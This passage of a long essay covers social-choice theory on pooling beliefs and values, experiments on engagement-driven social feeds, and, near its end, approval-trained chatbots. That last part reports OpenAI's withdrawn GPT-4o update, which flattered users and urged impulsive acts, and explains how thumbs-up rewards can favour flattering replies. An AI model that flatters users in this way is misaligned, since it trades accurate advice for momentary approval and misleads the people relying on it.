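Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore restrict the Pareto principle to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. A bet on a coin that everyone considers fair would qualify, but the duel would not. They prove that society satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition applies only where people's beliefs already agree. Further conditions are needed to keep all the weights positive, since without them one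 person could still determine society's preferences.

With equal weights, society would put the first man's chance of winning at (0.85 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.5 and value the duel at −2 for each man. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that anyone should forbid it. They also think their result matters politically, because if combining everyone's views were impossible, a president who had won by a narrow majority might feel free to ignore the minority.

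### Beliefs can be wrong in ways that tastes cannot

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the old way of life destroyed, but they dislike making the poor more comfortable because they fear the poor will demand more say in politics. Sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable, though they dislike losing the old way of life. Each group supports the bridge because it cares more about the result it likes. Mongin says an observer has no more reason to endorse this agreement than the one based on conflicting beliefs.

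This seems to go too far, because the cynics and sentimentalists know what they are getting and have accepted its drawbacks, as people do in most compromises. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that when people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one person is mistaken, which isn't true when their tastes differ. They would count a trade as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and everyone would also prefer it under some single shared belief. Insurance usually passes this test. Ana and her insurer can agree on the chance of a fire and still both gain, because she dislikes risk more than the insurer does. The duel fails because each man needs a better than five in six chance of winning, and no single belief can give both of them that.

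The same distinction applies to the widower. If the companion replaces his 70 per cent with its own 30 per cent but keeps his scores of 10 and −10, it is correcting a belief, much as an AI does when it works out a person's informed preferences, and he could ask for evidence that his odds are wrong. Refusing him on that basis would be paternalism about means. If the companion instead scored a successful evening at 0 because it decided that comfort from an imitation of his wife was worthless, it would be overriding his values, and no evidence would show that he is wrong to want that comfort.

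An AI that watches only what people do may not be able to tell their beliefs from their values. Suppose Ana opens the Engaging feed even though it may make her tired. She might think she has a 10 per cent chance of a bad day and would lose 10 points of utility if it happened, or a 50 per cent chance and would lose 2. The expected loss is 1 point in both cases, so she makes the same choice. If the real chance is 50 per cent, her belief needs correcting only in the first case. Savage showed that one can separate a person's beliefs from their values by studying enough of their choices, but he had to assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. An AI could also ask Ana how likely she thinks a bad day is.

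### Why averaging can lose information

Averaging beliefs can give absurd answers when people know different things, even though it seems modest and fair. Mongin shows this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, say a tenth. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. The AI has to judge whether they drew an even number of white balls, which means none or two.

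Both draw white. Ana reasons that the number is even only if Ben drew white too, so she says 10 per cent, and Ben says the same. Any average of their answers is 10 per cent. But each would have said 90 per cent after drawing a black ball, so an AI that considers why they said 10 per cent can infer that both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

This is a problem for the restricted Pareto condition as well as for averaging, because Ana and Ben agree completely about the probability. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls such spurious agreement "complementary ignorance". If Ana and Ben told each other their answers, each would realize what the other had drawn, and they would agree on the right answer. So an AI should try to get people to share what they know before it combines their opinions. The widower may know that he slept better after the last few evenings, and the companion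 may know how similar users fared. They should share this evidence before anyone averages 30 and 70.

Some disagreement will probably remain. One response is to let society keep a range of probabilities instead of a single average. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a principle under which society respects unanimous preferences when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes. Under this principle, every probability in society's range must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities. For the widower and his companion, the range could run from 30 to 70 per cent, and the value of the evenings from −4 to 4. These ranges accurately describe what they know, but don't determine whether the companion should speak as his wife tonight. The companion would need another rule, such as leaving the decision to him unless every value in the range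 is negative.

### Shifting weight to better predictors

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch explored the other way out, in which the weight each person gets depends on events. He imagines two people with different utilities and different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. Each knows what the other believes. They want a Pareto optimal policy, one that can't be made better for either of them without making it worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs.

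Critch proved that such a policy must do two things. It must use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has since observed. At any point, it picks the action that maximizes

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂[*U*₂],

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities the two people gave to the observations, and *E*₁[*U*₁] and *E*₂[*U*₂] are their expected utilities given those observations.

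Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and it rains. Ana gave rain a probability of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.1, so their weights are now 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. A gain of 1 point for Ana now outweighs any loss to Ben of less than 9 points. If they give the same probabilities the next day and it rains again, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. If they had given rain the same probability as each other, the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1, and the machine would have followed Harsanyi's rule.

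Any sensible forecaster relies more on people who have predicted well. What is strange about Critch's policy is that it also gives more weight to what those people want. The reason is that the policy settles bets between them. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects

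0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

whereas sharing the cake gives each of them only 20. No robot with fixed weights can match this. Whatever weights it uses, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

### Is the shift fair?

The argument for the shift is that both people would choose it, because both consider the resulting policy better than one with fixed weights. This could matter a great deal when the parties are powerful. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) have in mind two nations deciding whether to share a very powerful AI or race to build separate ones. The nations are less likely to race if the shared system looks more attractive to both.

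But the cake bet has the same structure as the duel. Alice prefers the bet to sharing only if she thinks the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if he thinks it is below one third, so no single belief would make them both want it. The bet is better only in the sense that each of them expects to win it. The bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, and sharing produces 40, so an observer who gives Alice and Bob equal weight will always prefer sharing.

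This suggests that Critch's result describes a bargain people would accept in advance, but doesn't show that the bargain is fair. Critch does not present Pareto optimality as sufficient, since a machine that served only Alice would also be Pareto optimal. Bets between informed adults are usually fair enough if they can bear the loss. But an AI that ran a town could keep shifting weight away from Ben for years, until he had almost no influence over his own schools and streets, because he was bad at predicting the weather. People often have false beliefs through no fault of their own. If the Engaging feed misinformed Ben, the town's AI would reduce his influence for believing it.

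People might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the policy is attractive only if the parties remain willing to honour it once the bets are settled. When Bob sees a red cake, he will want to renegotiate. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the others believe and still doesn't want to change their mind. The residents of a town have rarely discussed their disagreements that thoroughly. If they haven't, the AI should help them exchange information before it treats their differences as bets.

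### Judging beforehand or by the outcome

These disputes come from a disagreement about when to apply the Pareto principle. On the ex ante approach, society respects what people prefer beforehand, given their own beliefs. On the ex post approach, it respects what people prefer among the possible outcomes, then weighs those outcomes by its own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that society can follow both approaches when everyone has the same probabilities, but not in general when they differ. An ex ante AI would hold the duel and let the robot bet the cake, while an ex post AI that gave everyone equal weight would stop the duel and share the cake.

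The economist Peter Hammond defended the ex post approach in the early 1980s. He held that society should maximize expected utility as a rational person does, and its utility should depend on how people actually fare. He was uneasy about plans that look equal beforehand but turn out very unequal. For example, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but one of them is certain to end up with nothing. An impartial robot that agreed to the bet would have reason to break its promise as soon as it saw the cake.

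Mongin agrees that the preferences people hold beforehand needn't bind society when their beliefs conflict, but he finds the ex post approach incomplete because it gives no source for society's probabilities beyond the vague advice to use all relevant information. He also takes seriously an objection from John Broome and others that outcomes are never final. Winning the duel might lead to a long and happy life or to arrest for murder, and people may disagree about the odds of each. An "outcome" is therefore another gamble, and it seems arbitrary to respect people's preferences about outcomes but not about the gambles that lead to them.

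This last objection is good in theory but may matter less in practice. Ana and Ben can disagree about what a good night's sleep will lead to in ten years and still agree that it is better than a bad one. The question of where the probabilities come from is harder to avoid. If an AI judges by outcomes and uses its own forecasts, its developer in effect becomes Hylland and Zeckhauser's dictator about matters of fact. That might be acceptable for weather forecasts, which anyone can check, but it is much more worrying if the AI is predicting whether a political party's policies will work.

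The ex post approach can also be too restrictive. Most people who open a restaurant probably overestimate its chances, and an AI that acted only on its own odds might refuse to help any of them. When Ana is risking mainly her own money, there is a strong case for letting her act on her own beliefs after the AI has told her the odds. This case rests on her authority over her own life, so it holds even if her beliefs are inaccurate. It is weaker when the AI is choosing for the whole town, because residents who never agreed to a bet would suffer from other people's mistakes.

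The ex post approach therefore seems better for the town's feed, provided that the residents can see and challenge the AI's probabilities. The AI could publish a forecast of how each feed will affect people's sleep, try the feeds with different groups of residents, and compare the results with everyone's predictions. If Ben was wrong about the Quiet feed, the AI would rely less on his forecasts, but it would still count his sleep and wants as much as anyone else's.

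## Do recommender systems that follow behaviour serve their users?

Researchers and companies have already compared different feeds on real platforms, much as the town's AI might. The results depend on whether they measure how much people use a feed, what people say they want, or how well people fare.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Suppose a host refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take them away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a model of social media around this problem. They assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so any failure comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed.

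The model divides a user such as Ana into two selves. Her impulsive self reacts to the post in front of her. Her reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when the impulsive self has lost interest. Four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a post to her reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time a post takes.
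- *q* is the chance, after each post, that her reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to.

Her reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. She then keeps scrolling for as long as the posts hook her, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average and costs her *W* each time. The expected length of her session, *T*, and her expected net benefit, *S*, are therefore

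*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If *S* would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so Ana wants ten posts. The table shows what happens as the company picks posts that are more likely to hook her.

| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts she wants | Posts she reads | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
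| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she would have read 29 posts at a net loss of 9, so she stays away. The company would see her sessions nearly double and then stop without warning. Some of the heaviest users leave in a similar way, announcing one day that they are deleting their accounts.

Suppose instead that the company finds posts that never hook her but interest her for longer, so that she wants 19 of them. She reads 19 posts, as she did when the chance of being hooked was 0.9, but her net benefit is 19 instead of 1. The company can't tell from the length of her sessions which of these changes it has made.

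A post that hooks people may also be good for them. If a post's value to Ana rises with its power to hook her, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, her net benefit climbs from 10 to about 14.7 as *p* rises to 0.68, then falls to zero when *p* is about 0.95. A company that maximized the length of her sessions would choose the point where her net benefit is zero.

### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is not the best one for users, then compared with the best one it must hook them more, keep them interested for longer while giving them less per post, or both. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have taught the same thing.

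Engagement is therefore a good guide when no posts hook people much and all posts are about equally valuable. Suppose the chance of being hooked is never above *a*, and the average value of a post is always within *b* of some figure *v*₀. By maximizing engagement, the company then costs the user at most

2*bT*\* + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*),

where *T*\* is the length of a session on the best feed. If *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.1, *v*₀ is 2 and *T*\* is 10, the loss is at most 2.1, out of a net benefit of roughly 10. Almost all of that comes from *b*, because a slightly worse post costs little but a slightly worse feed costs a little on every post.

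A company can't observe *p*, *q* or *v*, but it can ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It can also ask how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but hard to leave.

Some evidence suggests that many people use social media for longer than they want to. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some smartphone users a tool for limiting their future screen time. People with the tool used social media and similar apps about 16 per cent less, even though setting a limit was optional. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

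The model leaves out some of what people mean by addiction. In it, past use doesn't change what Ana wants later, and she correctly foresees whether a visit will be worth it, so the model can't describe someone who opens an app every night and regrets it every morning. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Sugden, who defended Joe's freedom to buy a lottery ticket in one mood and sell it in another, would presumably say that the Ana who scrolls at midnight is as much Ana as the one who planned to stop.

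### What it costs a user to steer the algorithm

If the company can't tell what Ana wants, perhaps she can teach it by ignoring posts she doesn't value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In its model, Ana's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and her impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to prolong engagement, and it uses her decisions to infer what kind of user she is.

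Suppose Ana wants calm music while she works. It is worth 5 to her, while songs by a favourite singer are worth 4 because they distract her, though they hold her attention twice as long. Each time she refuses one of these songs, she gives up 4 now for the chance of a 5 later. Shirali considers the hard case in which so many other users want the distracting songs that half-hearted refusals won't change the recommendations. Ana should then refuse only if the number of recommendations she looks ahead is greater than

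*r*(*b*)/(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)) = 5/(5 − 4) = 5,

where *r*(*b*) is the reward from calm music and *r*(*a*) the reward from the distracting songs. If she looks ahead less far, she accepts whatever the algorithm offers, and it never learns that she wanted something else. Oddly, the burden is heaviest when the two kinds of music are almost equally good. If the singer's songs were worth only 1 to her, looking two recommendations ahead would be more than enough.

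Users can steer an algorithm more easily if they can send a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose Ana can press a button that brings her no benefit and takes 0.5 units of effort. Only someone who really disliked the recommendation would press it, so the algorithm can learn from the press even if she then listens to some of the songs. In this example, she has to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead with the button, compared with 5 without it.

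Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has already worked out their strategies, so real users probably have a harder time. Many platforms have a button of this kind, labelled "show less" or something similar, but *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people rarely use such controls and that they often don't work. The paper's alternative lets people type what they want, such as respectful posts from another perspective. It scores how well each item fits the request and adds that to the usual score for predicted engagement. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with this system, and engagement did not fall. That is promising, but the group was small, and few people choose films against their better judgement.

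### What Twitter's algorithm added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter in February 2023 to test whether its engagement-based feed showed people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

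Angry people may follow angry accounts, but the comparison with the chronological feed rules this out as the cause of any difference between the feeds. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
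| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Users preferred the algorithm's choices slightly overall, by 0.06, so the audit doesn't show that the algorithm served them badly in general. It did serve them badly on politics, where it chose much angrier tweets that they wanted less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. If time spent were a good measure of what users value, we would expect them to have preferred the algorithm's tweets by a larger margin.

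Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's.

But the feed based on what readers said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

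A feed ranked by stated preferences could therefore show people more from those who already agree with them. This may not harm Ana, who may have a more pleasant evening. It is more likely to harm the town, whose residents have to vote together and may understand one another less well. Milli and colleagues could remove much of the problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, but that adds their own judgement about what people should see.

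The drawback is also uncertain, because the third feed drew on few tweets, half of them chosen for engagement. There may have been hardly any civil tweets from the other side for users to choose. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit covered a single point in time. The audit may also understate the algorithm's influence, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them, and those accounts' tweets then appear in the chronological feed.

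### Which behaviour the algorithm follows

A later study suggests that the trouble may lie more in which behaviour the systems follow than in following behaviour at all. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal success, and compared their answers with the values expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024.

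Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (average correlation 0.30). But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that expressed values its users cared about less (average correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

The posts that people liked and shared fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that went against their values. People often reply to argue. According to code the company published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ben replies to a post that mocks him, the algorithm may show him more posts like it, and he may reply to those too.

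Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they had only 961 acts of engagement from 149 people. If the explanation is right, X could serve its users better by changing a few weights, without asking anyone about their preferences. A like is also behaviour, but it is usually closer to an endorsement.

### Posts that users thought bad for the world

In 2020 Facebook tried using people's judgements directly. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), in The New York Times, reported that the company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. Facebook trained a model to predict these answers and tested a feed that moved posts down if the predicted answer was "bad".

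When Facebook demoted objectionable posts in its feed, people saw fewer of them but opened Facebook less often. Its staff then tested a weaker demotion, which left more of the posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and the company approved it. Input's *Facebook could make a nicer news feed but it would hurt revenue*, a summary of the same reporting, describes the most effective of several such tools as diluted, dropped or temporary. Gizmodo adds that policy executives blocked or tried to weaken limits on posts that were "bad for the world".

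Facebook may have chosen its own revenue over its users' good, but the test doesn't establish that. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a drop in visits would be a sign that people valued the new feed less. But many people open an app from habit, without reflecting, and for them fewer visits could be an improvement. To find out which explanation was right, Facebook would have had to ask the people who came less often whether they missed it.

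The survey also asked about the world rather than the person answering. Chloe might enjoy a false rumour about a politician and still admit that it was bad for the world. Demoting it would put her judgement about society ahead of her enjoyment, as a law she had voted for might do. Such a feed can be better for everyone even if no single user enjoys it more.

### Building different feeds

Outside researchers can't usually change a platform's algorithm, but Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed. William Brady and colleagues assigned each of 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the small number of extreme users who write much of the toxic material.

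Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure for political posts after the election, 57.3 per cent. People with the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to such posts.

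After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed. This is evidence against the common claim that people must enjoy divisive posts if they click on them. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the experiment provides little evidence about feeds that do increase engagement. The results also may not generalize, because Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment covered eight weeks around an election.

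Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For six months around the same election, a browser extension changed what most of them saw. Five alternative algorithms promoted posts that might reduce conflict, such as posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, or reliable news on topics the user already followed. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

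On average, the new algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The algorithms had no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that a platform could achieve more by changing its algorithm for everyone, since the extension didn't work on phones and gave people who post no reason to write differently.

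The result suggests that a feed can reduce polarization without losing much engagement. It gives less reason to think that a feed designed to be better for society would also be better for each person who uses it.

### A reminder that kept people awake

Even a feature meant to protect users can backfire if the algorithm learns from their response to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign in the spring of 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of these videos for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each of them had received one.

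Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Only 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. When those users watched a celebrity tell them to go to sleep, the algorithm detected their interest and recommended more celebrity videos. If the town's AI sent Ana a charming bedtime message and then learned from her response, the message could likewise give her another reason to stay up.

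Luo and colleagues describe this as a correction, because the algorithm now matched videos more closely to people's tastes. The campaign succeeded by the standard of revealed wants. It is less clear whether it harmed anyone's welfare, since they measured use and not sleep. More scrolling at three in the morning is a bad sign, though. The campaign also combined a reminder with a celebrity, so it doesn't show that reminders alone fail. A plain message might have worked if the algorithm had not been allowed to learn from it.

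### Why some experiments found nothing

Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments that changed users' feeds on Facebook and Instagram. They gave some users a chronological feed and, in separate experiments, removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. They found that none of these changes affected polarization.

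Algorithms may matter less than their critics think, because most people have firm political views and many other sources of information, and they rarely see the worst material. Or the experiments may have changed the wrong thing, since a chronological feed is still full of whatever people have learned to post for attention.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a third explanation. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, moving people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. People who had used the algorithm had already followed accounts it recommended, and they kept seeing posts from those accounts after it was switched off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off could therefore find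 no effect even if the algorithm had changed people earlier.

These findings are about political attitudes, not welfare. A feed could leave Ana's politics unchanged and still make her lose an hour of sleep every night.

### When everyone would rather that nobody used it

Even when people's behaviour matches what they want, they can all end up worse off. Suppose Ana gets a utility of 3 from using the Engaging feed when her neighbours use it, 0 from staying away while they use it, and 5 if nobody uses it. She opens the feed because 3 is better than 0. Ben and Chloe are in the same position, so all of them get 3 when they could have had 5.

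Ana would click the same way with perfect information and self-control, so correcting her preferences for ignorance or poor self-control would change nothing. Her click shows that she prefers using the feed to being left out, but she never gets to choose a town without the feed. An AI that learned only from clicks would have no evidence that anyone wanted such a town.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth tested for such traps in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks, and told them that some of their choices would be carried out. The students also put a dollar value on an arrangement in which other students gave up their accounts at the same time.

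| Average value to users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The usual way to measure what a product is worth to its users counts only what each person would lose by giving it up while everyone else kept it. By this measure, TikTok is worth $59 to the average user. Yet that user would pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave the platform. Students without accounts would pay even more for the others to leave.

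Bursztyn and his co-authors attribute much of this to the fear of missing out, which makes people who don't use a platform worse off. Some students might also want everybody off TikTok because it would help them stop using it, which is a problem of self-control. Others might think TikTok is bad for their friends, in which case the $28 partly reflects what they want for other people, and Dworkin would exclude that part. Students also live unusually close together, so the pressure to use TikTok may be weaker for a retired person whose friends don't use it.

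If the trap is real, neither changing how posts are ranked nor giving each person a button to leave will fully remove it. People would have to leave together, by agreement or through something like a law on feeds. But a popular platform isn't necessarily a trap. For example, people would presumably pay a great deal to stop everyone else from giving up the telephone.

### What happens when people leave

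Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who stop using social media for an experiment do not seem less happy, and some seem happier. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow, reports the best-known experiment. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user had asked for about $100 to do this.

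Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. Their well-being improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index. They became less polarized on political issues but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group did, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

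People demanded $100 to leave Facebook, although leaving made them feel slightly better. This needs explaining if people choose what is best for them. They may have misjudged life without Facebook, which would explain why they valued it less afterwards. But most still wanted a substantial sum to leave again, so correcting the mistake removed only a small part of the value they put on Facebook. They may also have wanted it for reasons other than their mood, such as following the news or keeping in touch with relatives, just as the medical students had reasons other than happiness for their hospital rankings.

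Allcott, Gentzkow and many colleagues later ran a much larger experiment around the 2020 US election (listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). They paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote and compared them with others who left for only one week. The effects on polarization were close to zero, unlike those in 2018. In a separate 2025 paper, the team reported that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram.

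These gains are smaller than public alarm about social media would suggest, and the experiments may overstate them. People paid to leave Facebook know they have left, and may report feeling better because they think they should. Neither experiment included people who would have refused the money, and those people may need the platforms most. The experiments also removed messages, groups and family photographs along with the feed, so they can't isolate the effect of ranking posts.

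The measured gains may also understate the benefit of leaving together. The people who left did so while their friends stayed, so they experienced the missing out that keeps Bursztyn's students from leaving. If missing out does people a lot of harm, they would benefit more from leaving together. A town could test this by closing the Engaging feed to everyone for a month, measuring how people slept and felt, and then asking whether they wanted it back.

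## Do assistants trained on approval serve their users?

A thumbs-up seems to be better evidence of what a user wants than a click, because the user gives it deliberately after reading the reply. But users usually give it before they have acted on the reply or found out whether it was right, so an assistant trained on these ratings may learn to write replies that please them only while they are reading.

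### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the update it discusses, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

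Adding users' thumbs-up ratings to the training signals can favour flattery even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model. In an invented example, Ana says she will resign tomorrow and live on her savings. A reply pointing out that her savings will last two months scores 8 on the older signals, and 60 per cent of users would give it a thumbs-up. A reply praising her courage scores 6, and 90 per cent would give it a thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up rate has a weight of *w*, the two replies score 8 + 0.6*w* and 6 + 0.9*w*, so the praise wins once *w* is above about 6.7.

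In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy only partly to ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to check their impression against. It sided with the users and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

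In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be a better measure of what users want, but it would still measure their wants rather than their interests. In its second statement, OpenAI went further and said it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, which is closer to a trustee's view of the job than a delegate's.

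The few users who tested the update seemed to like it, but it also drew a public backlash, so the episode isn't clearly a case of people wanting something bad for them. People may have enjoyed each flattering reply but disliked the pattern once they noticed it. The test users may have differed from the rest, or the loudest critics may have seen only other users' screenshots. OpenAI's statements don't establish which explanation is right.

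When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users who were very fond of the older model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had already rolled back the flattering April update to GPT-4o, so the protest isn't evidence that these users wanted flattery. They had months to think about the model and said explicitly that they wanted it back, which shows that their liking for it was more than a momentary reaction to a pleasant reply. On most accounts that is a real want, whether or not the model was good for them.

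Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, says developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

### How often assistants side with the user

The rollback did not return users to a neutral assistant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with advice from columnists and popular answers on Reddit. GPT-4o, one of the tested models, also judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

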